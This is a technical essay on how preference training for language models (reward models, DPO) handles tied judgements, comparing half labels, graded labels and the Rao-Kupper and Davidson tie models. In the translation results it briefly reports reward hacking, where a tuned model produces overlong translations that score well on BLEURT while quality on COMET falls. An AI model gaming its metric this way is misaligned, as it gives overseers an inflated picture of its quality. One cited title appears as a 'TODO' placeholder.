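Preference-based training used equal labels for ties before it was applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Annotators could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers put all the label's weight on a preferred clip and split it evenly between clips judged equal. They left pairs that an annotator couldn't compare out of the database.

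Christiano and colleagues instructed annotators to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task in which a pendulum should point upward, they warned that there would be many ties in which it had fallen down, and many "can't tells" in which it was off the side of the screen. Two failures therefore counted as a tie and received a half label, just like two successes.

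"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" states in a footnote about simulated annotators that ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. It compares six variations of its method, and none changes how ties are treated.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) also treated ties as 50% labels when training reward models for a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that looked up answers with a text-based web browser. Annotators compared two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle. The final reward models trained on about 16,000 comparisons. Each comparison took roughly ten minutes, so deleting the ties would have thrown away a lot of paid work.

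WebGPT's annotators recorded how strong each preference was, but Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" with "better" and treated both simply as wins when training the reward model. The scale also had no option for two bad answers, so annotators probably chose "Equally good" for some pairs that were equally bad.

### From ties to degrees of preference

If a tie can have a label of 0.5, a slight preference can have a label somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, worked out this idea for any number of levels. Their loss for a pair with label $z$ is

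$$L_z(d) = -z\log\sigma(d) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-d)$$

and its slope is $\sigma(d)-z$. The loss is lowest when the predicted chance of winning equals the label, at a gap of $\log\frac{z}{1-z}$. A label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 1.10 and a label of 0.8 to a gap of 1.39. An ordinary winner has a label of 1 and no such target, so its loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. The same loss works in DPO, with DPO's reward gap in place of $d$.

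Liu and colleagues cite Llama 3 as an example of how pipelines usually handle this information. Meta collected four degrees of preference, from "significantly better" to "marginally better", then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

The method depends on the assumption that the average label on a pair equals the share of the whole population that prefers answer 1. The paper calls this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses varied widely, but their average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

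Suppose 80% of people prefer answer 1. If annotators must pick a winner, 80% of the labels are 1 and 20% are 0. If they can also call a tie, labeled 0.5, they might choose answer 1 60% of the time and call a tie 40% of the time, which also gives an average label of 0.8. Because the loss is linear in $z$, both sets of labels give the same expected loss, and a reward model with unlimited data would learn the same thing from either.

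With limited data, finer labels help because they vary less. The table shows the variance of a single label in this example, if annotators use only the two levels on either side of the true share:

| Available labels | Labels on the pair | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% at 1, 20% at 0 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% at 1, 40% at 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 20% at 1, 80% at 0.75 | 0.01 |
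| The exact share | all at 0.8 | 0 |

The variance of the label is also the variance of the slope, so a tie option removes more than half of this noise here. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels reduce Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. This measure appears in standard limits on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The theorem shows that finer labels should help, but not by how much.

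One study tested softened labels with simulated annotators. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the "true" preference probabilities, and the study trained reward models with 1 and 2 billion parameters on labels derived from them. One experiment compared four kinds of label: the exact probability, five levels, three levels and a plain winner. In the five-level version, "slightly better" had a label of 0.8. Finer labels produced more accurate reward models, both on pairs like the training data and on pairs from elsewhere.

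In the other experiment, which is more relevant to ties, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share that were ties. A moderate share of ties improved accuracy on pairs like the training data, but results on other data were mixed. Since the total was fixed, each tie replaced a decided pair, which makes the improvement more impressive than if they had added ties to the dataset. Training on ties alone failed, which is unsurprising because a reward model can minimize the half-label loss on every pair by giving all answers the same score.

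Both experiments support the statistical argument, but they can't show whether human annotators meet the assumption, because the simulation was built to meet it. The exact-probability condition is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's probabilities, and these are more precise than anything human annotators provide.

Labeling a tie as 0.5 also assumes that the people who press "tie" would split evenly if they had to choose. Suppose again that 80% of people would prefer answer 1 if they had to choose. With a tie button, 60% pick answer 1, 10% pick answer 2 and 30% press "tie". Two thirds of those who press "tie" lean toward answer 1, so the average label is 0.75 instead of 0.8, and the learned reward gap is smaller than the true one.

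Slight preferences raise a similar problem, because "slightly better" has no fixed numerical value. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that it means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This gives everyone the same definition, but estimating what other people would choose is harder than choosing. Their experiments used 0.8 instead of 0.75, which widens the target gap by about a quarter. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) argue that numerical ratings of strength are poorly calibrated, because annotators who agree on the better answer may still give inconsistent scores. They propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger instead.

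Preference strength can also be represented by a margin $m$ subtracted from the reward gap $d$ between the winner and loser. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(d-m)$, with larger margins for stronger preferences. Training on this loss always pushes the winner's reward further up, and a larger margin strengthens the push. With a graded label, the push stops when the gap reaches its target and reverses if the gap exceeds it. The margin loss can't represent a tie because it requires a winner even when $m$ is zero.

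When several people have judged the same pair, a pipeline can avoid the calibration problem by using the share of votes for answer 1 as the label. If three of four annotators prefer answer 1, the label is 0.75. Training on four separate rows, three with answer 1 as the winner and one with answer 2, gives the same average gradient. An even split gives a label of 0.5, even if no annotator marked the pair as a tie.

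### The relation to label smoothing

Label smoothing is a common technique in machine learning that makes training targets less extreme to discourage overconfidence. For a preference pair, it replaces the winner's label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and the loser's label of 0 with $\varepsilon$. The resulting loss is a mixture of two losses that have already appeared:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-2\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{winner}} + 2\varepsilon\,L_{\text{half}}$$

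Here $L_{\text{winner}}$ is the ordinary loss with one marked winner. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is the same as treating every decided pair as 80% a win and 20% a tie, which makes the target gap $\log 9$, about 2.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, every pair has a label of 0.5.

Label smoothing uses the same formula as graded labels, but it softens every label by the same amount, however hard the annotator found the choice. Graded labels are softer where annotators reported a smaller difference between the responses. Smoothing alone also does nothing for ties, because it requires a preferred response to start from.

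Christiano and colleagues used a related correction. They assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, so they changed the predicted chance of winning from $\sigma(d)$ to $0.9\,\sigma(d)+0.05$. This keeps the prediction between 5% and 95% without changing the label.

This makes a large difference when the reward model's scores contradict the label. Suppose the marked winner scores 5 points below the loser. The ordinary loss has a slope of −0.99, and smoothing with $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 barely reduces it, to −0.94. Assuming random answers instead gives a slope of only −0.11, because the loss then treats the label as a probable mistake, and the pair has little effect on training. With either correction, the target for a half label is still a gap of zero.

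### When "equal" is the wrong label

Training on a label of 0.5 moves the reward gap between the two responses toward zero whether the annotator meant "equally good", "equally bad" or "no idea", although only the first two judgements are evidence about the gap.

A half label correctly marks two equally good answers as tied. It can also help the reward model rank answers that were not compared directly. If a third answer to the same prompt beats answer 1, and answers 1 and 2 are tied, the model can learn that the third answer beats answer 2 as well. Deleting the tie would remove that evidence. Ties between good answers may also help a model generalize by weakening its reliance on spurious features such as length.

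The half label is also accurate for two equally bad answers, but it describes only the gap between them and omits the most important part of the judgement, that both are bad. This mattered less for the fallen pendulums, because annotators also compared clips of fallen pendulums with clips of upright ones, and those comparisons taught the reward model that falling was bad. Language model pairs compare answers to the same prompt. If both answers are bad and the dataset has no better answer to that prompt, nothing in the data for that prompt lowers their rewards. In DPO, the half label trains the model to preserve the reference model's relative odds of writing one bad answer or the other, but does nothing to make both less likely.

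The votes that Chen and colleagues tracked suggest that one of the two rejected answers is often better than the other. When it is, a half label also wrongly trains the reward model to score them equally.

Half labels are least suited to "no idea" responses. Suppose two answers recommend different doses of a drug, and 95% of pharmacists would prefer the first. An annotator without medical training can't tell which is right, so the script records a half label. If the reward model has already learned the pharmacists' preference, the half label has a slope of 0.45 in the wrong direction, almost as strong as the slope of 0.5 for a decided pair on which the model has no opinion yet. Deleting the pair would have had no effect on the gap between the two answers' rewards. Half labels are also a poor fit for pairs that nobody has judged, since they would record a judgement that no one made.

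A pipeline can avoid wrong half labels only if its annotation form records why a pair has no winner, as Christiano and colleagues' form did. If a form combines "both bad" and "cannot judge" in one option, a half label will be wrong for an unknown share of those pairs.

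## Loss functions that include a tie as an outcome

A half label keeps a tie in the training data, but the model behind the loss still can't predict ties because it has only two outcomes. Statisticians who study taste tests and tournaments solved this problem decades ago by adding a tie as a third outcome. The loss on a pair is then the negative logarithm of the probability of the outcome the annotator chose.

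### Two models of a tie

The Bradley-Terry model can be interpreted as describing a judge who perceives the reward gap $d$ (the reward of answer 1 minus that of answer 2) plus random noise, and picks answer 1 if the total is above zero. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the judge picks answer 1 with probability $\sigma(d)$.

Rao and Kupper (1967), in *Ties in Paired-Comparison Experiments*, add a threshold below which the judge notices no difference. Answer 1 wins only if the perceived gap is above the threshold, answer 2 wins only if it is below minus the threshold, and anything in between is a tie. If the threshold is $\log \nu$, the probabilities are

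$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \log\nu), \qquad P(2 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - \log\nu)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,P(1 \text{ wins})\,P(2 \text{ wins})$$

Larger values of the tie parameter $\nu$ make ties more likely. When $\nu = 1$, the threshold is zero, so ties are impossible and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Davidson (1970), in *On Extending the Bradley-Terry Model to Accommodate Ties in Paired Comparison Experiments*, has no threshold. He keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between the two answers, so that answer 1 wins $e^d$ times as often as answer 2, and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product). This gives

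$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}$$

Here a tie has probability 0 when the tie parameter is 0. Some texts leave out the factor of 2, so their tie parameter is twice as large for the same model.

For two equally good answers, $d$ is zero. The chance of a tie is then $\frac{\nu-1}{\nu+1}$ in the Rao-Kupper model and $\frac{\nu}{1+\nu}$ in Davidson's. A tie parameter of 3 in the first formula, or 1 in the second, makes equal answers tie half the time, and each answer wins a quarter of the time. With those settings, the models diverge as the gap grows:

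| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: better answer wins | Rao-Kupper: tie | Davidson: better answer wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 24.6% | 53.4% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 4.6% | 77.6% | 21.0% |

When the rewards of two answers differ by 4, Davidson's model assigns a tie a probability of about 20%, while the Rao-Kupper model assigns it less than 5%. The Rao-Kupper model seems to better describe a careful judge who calls a tie only when the answers look alike. Davidson's model would give a smaller loss when a hurried website visitor presses "tie" even though one answer is clearly better.

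The two models also put rewards on different scales. When ties are excluded, a reward gap of 1 gives the better answer 73% of the votes in Davidson's model, as in Bradley-Terry, but 81% in the Rao-Kupper model.

The tie parameter should be $\frac{1+t}{1-t}$ for Rao-Kupper and $\frac{t}{1-t}$ for Davidson, where $t$ is the share of equally good answer pairs that people call ties. On Chatbot Arena, pairs of nearly even models tied 21.1% of the time, which would give 1.53 and 0.27, well below 3 and 1. Those values are probably too low, since two equally good models often write answers of unequal quality to the same prompt. The parameter also depends on what people are asked to judge, since people in the HUMAINE study called far more ties on ethics than on the overall winner.

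### Putting the tie into DPO

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds both models into DPO, as DPO-RK and DPO-D. The reward gap is the same as in ordinary DPO, and only the formula that turns it into probabilities changes. Each training row needs a flag that marks it as decided or tied. The loss is $-\log P(\text{win})$ for the marked winner of a decided pair and $-\log P(\text{tie})$ for a tie.

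In DPO-RK, the loss on a decided pair won by answer 1 is $-\log\sigma(d - \log\nu)$. This is the margin loss, with the same margin of $\log\nu$ for every pair, or 1.10 when the tie parameter is 3. Its slope is $-\sigma(\log\nu - d)$. For a tie, taking the logarithm turns the product of the two win probabilities into a sum:

$$L_{\text{tie}}^{\text{RK}} = -\log\sigma(d - \log\nu) - \log\sigma(-d - \log\nu) - \log(\nu^2 - 1)$$

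The last term is constant, so it has no effect on training. Differentiating the other two gives

$$\frac{dL_{\text{tie}}^{\text{RK}}}{dd} = \sigma(\log\nu + d) - \sigma(\log\nu - d)$$

As with a half label, this moves the gap toward zero from either side.

Apart from the constant, $L_{\text{tie}}^{\text{RK}}$ is the sum of two margin losses, one with each answer as the winner. A team whose trainer accepts a margin can therefore use the Rao-Kupper loss without writing a new loss function. Each decided pair goes into the dataset once, each tie goes in twice, once in each order, and every row has a margin of $\log\nu$.

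Davidson's loss on a tie is

$$L_{\text{tie}}^{\text{D}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}\right) + \frac{d}{2} - \log 2\nu$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{tie}}^{\text{D}}}{dd} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{e^{-d} + \nu e^{-d/2}}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}$$

When the tie parameter is 1, the denominator is $(1 + e^{-d/2})^2$, and the slope of DPO-D's tie loss simplifies to $\sigma(d/2) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. The loss for a half label has a slope of $\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so DPO-D applies the same formula to half the gap.

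| Slope of the loss on a tie | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, tie parameter 3 | 0.037 | 0.366 | 0.854 |
| Half label | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.453 |
| Davidson, tie parameter 1 | 0.012 | 0.122 | 0.318 |

At a gap of 1, the Rao-Kupper loss pulls a tie toward zero three times as hard as Davidson's, with the half label in between. The losses also push decided pairs apart with different strengths. At the same gap, the slope on a correctly ordered decided pair is −0.525 for Rao-Kupper, −0.378 for Davidson and −0.269 for ordinary DPO. Relative to that push, the pull on a tie is 0.70 for Rao-Kupper, 0.32 for Davidson and 0.86 for the half label, so the half label pulls hardest on ties. This ratio matters more than the absolute slopes because the learning rate can rescale them.

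As the tie parameter in Davidson's model shrinks toward 0, the slope of the loss on a tie approaches that of a half label. As the Rao-Kupper parameter shrinks toward 1, the slope of that model's loss on a tie approaches that of a tie entered in both orders at full weight. In both models, a larger parameter makes the slope shallower at any nonzero reward gap, because it makes a tie at that gap more likely.

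In DPO, the effect of the tie parameter also depends on $\beta$, the constant that scales the reward. With a tie parameter of 3, the Rao-Kupper model gives the preferred response a 50% chance of winning when the reward gap is $\log 3$. If $\beta$ is 1, the tuned model reaches that gap by tripling the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. It has to multiply that ratio by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, if $\beta$ is 0.1. A tie parameter that works well at one value of $\beta$ may therefore work badly at another.

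### Three tasks with constructed ties

Chen and colleagues first tested their losses in 2024, on translation from Chinese and French into English and on summarization of posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used BLOOMZ-mt-7b for translation and Pythia-2.8B for summarization, open models from 2022 and 2023 that are far weaker than current ones. Every run used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much they would vary with a different one.

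Scoring models, not annotators, identified these ties. For translation, the language model wrote eight versions of each sentence, BLEURT (an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one) scored them, and the versions with the closest scores became a tie. For summarization, the ties were summaries that an earlier DPO model, trained on the same dataset, rated about equally. Both methods may produce ties in which a person would immediately prefer one answer. For example, a translation that drops a "not" could be tied with a correct one if BLEURT gives them similar scores.

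The experiments compared four systems. One used ordinary DPO on decided pairs alone, and the other three used ordinary DPO, DPO-RK and DPO-D on both decided pairs and ties. Ordinary DPO requires a winner for each pair, so when it was trained on ties, each tie still had a nominal winner.

In Chinese–English translation, adding ties to ordinary DPO slowed learning on the decided pairs. The reward gaps on decided pairs grew much less than they did without ties, and the gaps on ties hardly grew. The loss fell on decided pairs and rose on ties, and the updates stayed large for the whole run instead of shrinking. One would expect this from labels that force a distinction between answers with no consistent difference.

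### Performance for a given distance from the reference model

A tuned model can score better because it moved further from the reference model, so Chen and colleagues trained each system with many values of $\beta$ and compared scores at similar KL divergence. If two models score the same, the one that moved less is usually better, since it is less likely to have exploited flaws in the metric.

In one run with $\beta$ at 0.1 and no ties, ordinary DPO reached the highest BLEURT score of any Chinese–English system, 67.7. But its translations were three times as long as the human ones, and its score on COMET, a second automatic metric, fell from 77.9 before preference tuning to 70.2. Its KL divergence was 174, compared with 49 for DPO-RK at the same $\beta$. DPO-RK produced translations of nearly normal length and scored 80.2 on COMET.

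The table shows one run from each system, selected for high scores at low KL divergence. Since BLEURT was also used to choose the training pairs, COMET is the more independent check.

| System | Chinese–English: KL | BLEURT | COMET | French–English: KL | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0 | 61.6 | 77.9 | 0 | 74.8 | 85.4 |
| DPO without ties | 29.0 | 67.1 | 81.1 | 10.7 | 76.5 | 86.5 |
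| DPO with ties | 13.3 | 66.4 | 80.5 | 11.5 | 76.4 | 86.4 |
| DPO-RK with ties | 11.7 | 67.1 | 81.0 | 10.9 | 76.5 | 85.8 |
| DPO-D with ties | 13.3 | 67.1 | 81.1 | 10.3 | 76.6 | 86.3 |

For Chinese, DPO-RK and DPO-D match ordinary DPO with less than half the KL divergence. This may overstate their advantage, because 29.0 was the lowest KL divergence of any run of DPO without ties. A larger $\beta$ might have lowered it further with little loss of quality.

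In the French results, all the systems have runs at similar KL divergence and the advantage disappears, which suggests that this concern is real. Ordinary DPO without ties does as well as DPO-D and better than DPO-RK on COMET, and adding ties to ordinary DPO does almost no harm.

DPO-RK also produced overly long translations in French. At the largest $\beta$ tested, 1.2, its translations were 57% longer than the human ones, and COMET fell to 84.8, below the score before preference tuning. This fits what Chen and colleagues call reward hacking, in which a good BLEURT score occurs with a length ratio above 1.5 and a COMET score below its starting value. They suggest that a large KL divergence is a good indicator of reward hacking, but in this run it was only 11.8.

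The summarization results give the clearest support for the new losses. PairRM, a model that compares two answers, judged each system's summaries against 256 human-written ones. The KL divergence of each run is in brackets.

| System | Win rate at low KL | Win rate at moderate KL | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without ties | 59.0% (5.8) | 63.7% (10.0) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO with ties | 57.8% (7.6) | 57.4% (17.2) | 69.5% (70.7) |
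| DPO-RK with ties | 65.6% (6.2) | 68.0% (12.5) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| DPO-D with ties | 64.8% (6.8) | 67.2% (9.9) | 71.5% (54.1) |

Close to the reference model, DPO-RK and DPO-D have win rates roughly 4 to 7 points higher than ordinary DPO without ties. With only 256 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so no single difference is decisive, but the differences at low and moderate KL divergence are all in the same direction. If KL divergence doesn't matter, ordinary DPO without ties is as good as DPO-D and better than DPO-RK. The win rates also depend on PairRM. Chen and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 on eight sets of summaries and found similar results, though PairRM's win rates were higher in all eight, by up to 5 points.

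### Why ties hold the model back

The lower KL divergence has a theoretical explanation. Suppose we know the true chance of each outcome for a pair, and the chances follow Davidson's model. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible DPO-D model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\left(\frac{P(1 \text{ wins})}{P(2 \text{ wins})}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

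When two answers are equally good, their win probabilities are equal and the last factor is 1. The tuned model should then keep the reference model's ratio, as it should with a half label, so every tie in the dataset helps keep the tuned model close to the reference model.

The tie parameter doesn't appear in this equation. In Davidson's model, it changes how often people declare ties and how strongly the loss responds to them, but with perfect information it wouldn't change the final model. Ordinary DPO has the same equation because Davidson's model keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between the two wins. This explains why adding ties also reduced KL divergence in ordinary DPO. The nominal winners of tied pairs carried little consistent information, so on average the ties worked much like labels of one half with added noise.

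Chen and colleagues swapped the nominal winner and loser in every tie in the summarization data and trained ordinary DPO again, with $\beta$ at 0.3. The win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference well within the noise, so the nominal winners seem to have been close to arbitrary. Ordinary DPO trained without the ties had a win rate of 63.7%. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained with the ties marked as ties, reached 68.0% and 68.8%.

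These results are good evidence against giving constructed ties a nominal winner, but weaker evidence for a special tie loss, because none of the four systems used half labels. A half label would have removed the arbitrary winners with a much smaller change to DPO, and the slope of its loss on a tie is similar to Davidson's. The new losses also treat decided pairs differently. DPO-RK adds a margin to all of them, and the comparison doesn't separate the margin's effect from that of the ties. It still needs a run of ordinary DPO with half labels on the same pairs and a run of DPO-RK on the decided pairs alone.

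### Whether the trained model can recognize a tie

A loss that includes ties should also produce a model that can identify new ones. Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,980 decided pairs and 3,980 ties from a separate Chinese–English test set. They calculated each pair's reward gap in the trained model and used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formulas to classify the pair as decided or tied. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be right half the time. The results below are for models trained with $\beta$ at 0.1:

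| System and classifier | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on decided pairs | Accuracy on ties | Average gap on decided pairs | Standard deviation of the gap on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without ties, Rao-Kupper | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO with ties, Rao-Kupper | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| DPO-RK with ties, Rao-Kupper | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| DPO-D with ties, Davidson | 73.8% | 79.6% | 67.9% | 4.6 | 2.0 |

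Ordinary DPO trained without ties recognized only a third of them. Its average reward gap on ties was close to zero, at 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2, so individual ties often had large gaps in either direction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, most of these gaps imply near certainty that one answer is better. This is a drawback of discarding ties, since the model can't learn from the remaining data that some pairs have no better answer.

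DPO-RK reduced the standard deviation of the gap on ties to 1.3. Some of that reduction reflects smaller gaps overall, because its average gap on decided pairs is also lower, at 2.9 instead of 8.2. A fairer measure is the average gap on decided pairs divided by the standard deviation on ties. That ratio is 0.6 for DPO without ties, 0.5 for DPO with ties, 2.2 for DPO-RK and 2.3 for DPO-D. The new losses therefore separate ties from decided pairs, whereas adding ties with nominal winners to ordinary DPO only makes the gaps smaller.

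The choice of classifier affects the results somewhat. With the usual tie parameters, a tie is the most likely outcome for gaps below 0.85 in the Rao-Kupper model and below 1.39 in Davidson's, so the Davidson classifier should label more pairs as ties. For ordinary DPO trained without ties, it correctly identified 46.3% of ties, compared with 33.1% for the Rao-Kupper classifier, and raised overall accuracy to 65.3%. DPO-D leads ordinary DPO by 8.5 points under the Davidson classifier, while DPO-RK leads it by 13 points under the Rao-Kupper classifier.

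A larger $\beta$ kept the model closer to the reference but lowered every system's accuracy. At a $\beta$ of 1, DPO-RK classified 58.5% of the pairs correctly, while DPO without ties classified 50.1% correctly, no better than guessing. The settings that best preserved the reference model were also the worst at recognizing ties.

BLEURT labelled both the training and test pairs, so these figures measure how well the model predicts which pairs BLEURT labels as ties. They don't show whether the model would also identify pairs that people find equally good.

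### Newer tests and other tie losses

The 2025 conference version added experiments with other kinds of ties. In his conference slides, Chen describes one on Chinese–English translation in which two translations count as tied if metrics disagree on which is better. Such a tie is closer to disagreement between annotators than to indifference. He reports better results than ordinary DPO on every metric, with each system at the best of five values of $\beta$.

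The other experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a newer model that solved 70.9% of the test problems before preference tuning. The model wrote eight solutions to each training problem, and if all eight were correct, two chosen at random became a tie. Chen again reports better results than ordinary DPO and attributes them to the model keeping more of its correct answers. This is plausible because ties between correct solutions discourage the model from favouring one over another for no reason. Decided pairs can't do this for problems with eight correct solutions, since they never come from those problems.

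Pairing two solutions with correct final answers is also the most convincing way to construct ties in these experiments. A checker can confirm that both answers are right, so the label doesn't depend on a metric's sensitivity to small differences in quality. But this method works only for tasks with checkable answers, and even then one solution may be clearer than the other or reach the right answer despite a mistake.

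Other groups have developed similar losses. Because human labels are often noisy and ties are frequent, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to three outcomes and use it to tune language models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a Bradley-Terry model with ties to reward learning.

*Reward Lightning* (2026) also uses a Bradley-Terry loss that includes ties, in this case to train a video reward model, because the ordinary loss often produces sizeable reward gaps between tied videos. Its tie parameter is set to 5 and must be greater than 1, which suggests the Rao-Kupper form. If so, the probability of a tie between two equally good videos is two thirds.

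The most useful next test would use ties that annotators declared themselves. Chen and colleagues note that annotation guidelines often forbid ties, and suspect that forced choices have made preference data fit the Bradley-Terry model better than people's real preferences do. Such a test could start with Chatbot Arena's votes, which include hundreds of thousands of ties.

Those votes would also raise a problem that constructed ties avoid, because the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas, like the half label, depend only on the reward gap and so can't represent a voter's rejection of both answers.

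## How each treatment of ties distorts the learned reward gap

Many pipelines train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on judgements that included ties. The learned reward gap then depends on how the pipeline handled the ties, and more data doesn't correct the resulting error. The size of the error is easiest to see with unlimited judgements of a single pair, because there is no sampling noise.

### What the model fits

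Let $W$, $T$ and $L$ be the shares of annotators who pick the better answer, call a tie and pick the worse answer. Suppose the training data gives a total weight of $a$ to the better answer winning and $b$ to the worse answer winning. As with graded labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance that the better answer wins equals its share of the weight, $\frac{a}{a+b}$, so the model learns a reward gap of $\log\frac{a}{b}$.

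Discarding ties leaves only the wins and losses, while random winners give half of the ties to each answer:

$$g_{\text{discard}} = \log\frac{W}{L}, \qquad g_{\text{random}} = \log\frac{W + T/2}{L + T/2}$$

Labeling a tie as 0.5 gives the same average loss as picking a winner at random, so both lead to the same learned reward gap. Forcing annotators to choose has the same effect if those with no preference pick at random.

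Assigning ties a random winner always produces a smaller reward gap than discarding them, because it adds the same expected number of wins to both sides of the win ratio. If $T$ is the fraction of comparisons that are ties, this multiplies the amount by which the better answer's win rate exceeds 50% by $1-T$. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* similarly reports smaller margins between models on Chatbot Arena when ties are counted in other ways instead of dropped.

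Market researchers have the same problem when shoppers have no preference between two products. Quirk's, a market-research magazine, describes two common ways to split these responses, either evenly or in proportion to the votes of people who had a preference. A proportional split keeps the ratio of wins to losses, so it gives the same reward gap as discarding them, but it makes the sample look larger than it is.

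### A worked example

If the true reward gap is 1 and the tie parameters are again 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson, the Rao-Kupper model predicts 47.5% wins, 41.5% ties and 10.9% losses for the better answer. The Davidson model predicts 38.7% wins, 47.0% ties and 14.3% losses.

| Treatment of ties | Learned gap if ties follow Rao-Kupper | Learned gap if ties follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1.47 | 1.00 |
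| Half label or random winner | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Both orders, each at full weight | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Rao-Kupper loss, tie parameter 3 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Davidson loss, tie parameter 1 | 1.54 | 1.00 |

These are calculations from the formulas, not experimental results. They show that a loss with a tie outcome recovers the true gap only if its formula matches the way people declare ties. With the wrong formula, the error can be larger than if the ties were discarded.

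In both columns, the Davidson loss gives exactly twice the gap of a half label. When its tie parameter is 1, Davidson's model simplifies to

$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2)$$

When DPO-D's tie parameter is 1, the negative logarithms of its win and tie probabilities are, apart from a constant, twice the ordinary DPO loss and twice the half-label loss, both evaluated at half the gap. Halving the gap in DPO is the same as halving $\beta$, so DPO-D at this setting is DPO with half labels, half the $\beta$ and twice the loss. Chen and colleagues did not list half-label DPO among the systems they compared, but because of this equivalence, DPO-D's results at this setting are also evidence for half labels.

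### Why discarding is unbiased only under Davidson

Deleting ties leaves the ratio of wins to losses unchanged, and in Davidson's model the logarithm of that ratio is always the true gap.

In the Rao-Kupper model, the worse answer loses a larger share of its wins to ties than the better answer does. At a reward gap of 1, the better answer would win 73.1% of the time without ties, and the worse answer 26.9%. The threshold for noticing a difference turns 35% of the better answer's wins into ties and 59% of the worse answer's. The votes that remain after ties are dropped therefore overstate the better answer's advantage.

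| True gap | Discard, Rao-Kupper ties | Random winner, Rao-Kupper ties | Random winner, Davidson ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5.05 | 3.51 | 2.00 |

If ties follow the Rao-Kupper model, assigning them random winners biases the learned reward gap less than discarding them does, whatever the true gap. If they follow Davidson's model, discarding them introduces no bias. Determining which treatment is less biased for a particular dataset therefore requires knowing how its annotators decided to call a tie.

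The distortion is smaller when ties are rarer. Let $t$ be the share of equally good pairs that people call ties. Under the Rao-Kupper model, discarding ties multiplies small reward gaps by $1+t$, and assigning each tie a random winner multiplies them by $1-t^2$. Under the Davidson model, discarding ties leaves small gaps unchanged, and random winners multiply them by $1-t$. If $t$ is 21.1%, the tie rate between nearly even models on Chatbot Arena, discarding ties enlarges small gaps by 21% under Rao-Kupper. Random winners shrink them by 4% under Rao-Kupper and 21% under Davidson.

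### What a distorted gap does to the tuned model

Tuning against a reward with a KL penalty ideally multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is their reward gap. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 1 gives a factor of about 22,000. Stretching the gap to 1.47 raises the factor to about 2.4 million, while shrinking it to 0.77 lowers the factor to about 2,200, and shrinking it to 0.50 lowers it to about 148. The tuned model therefore moves further from the reference model when the gap is stretched and stays closer when it is shrunk.

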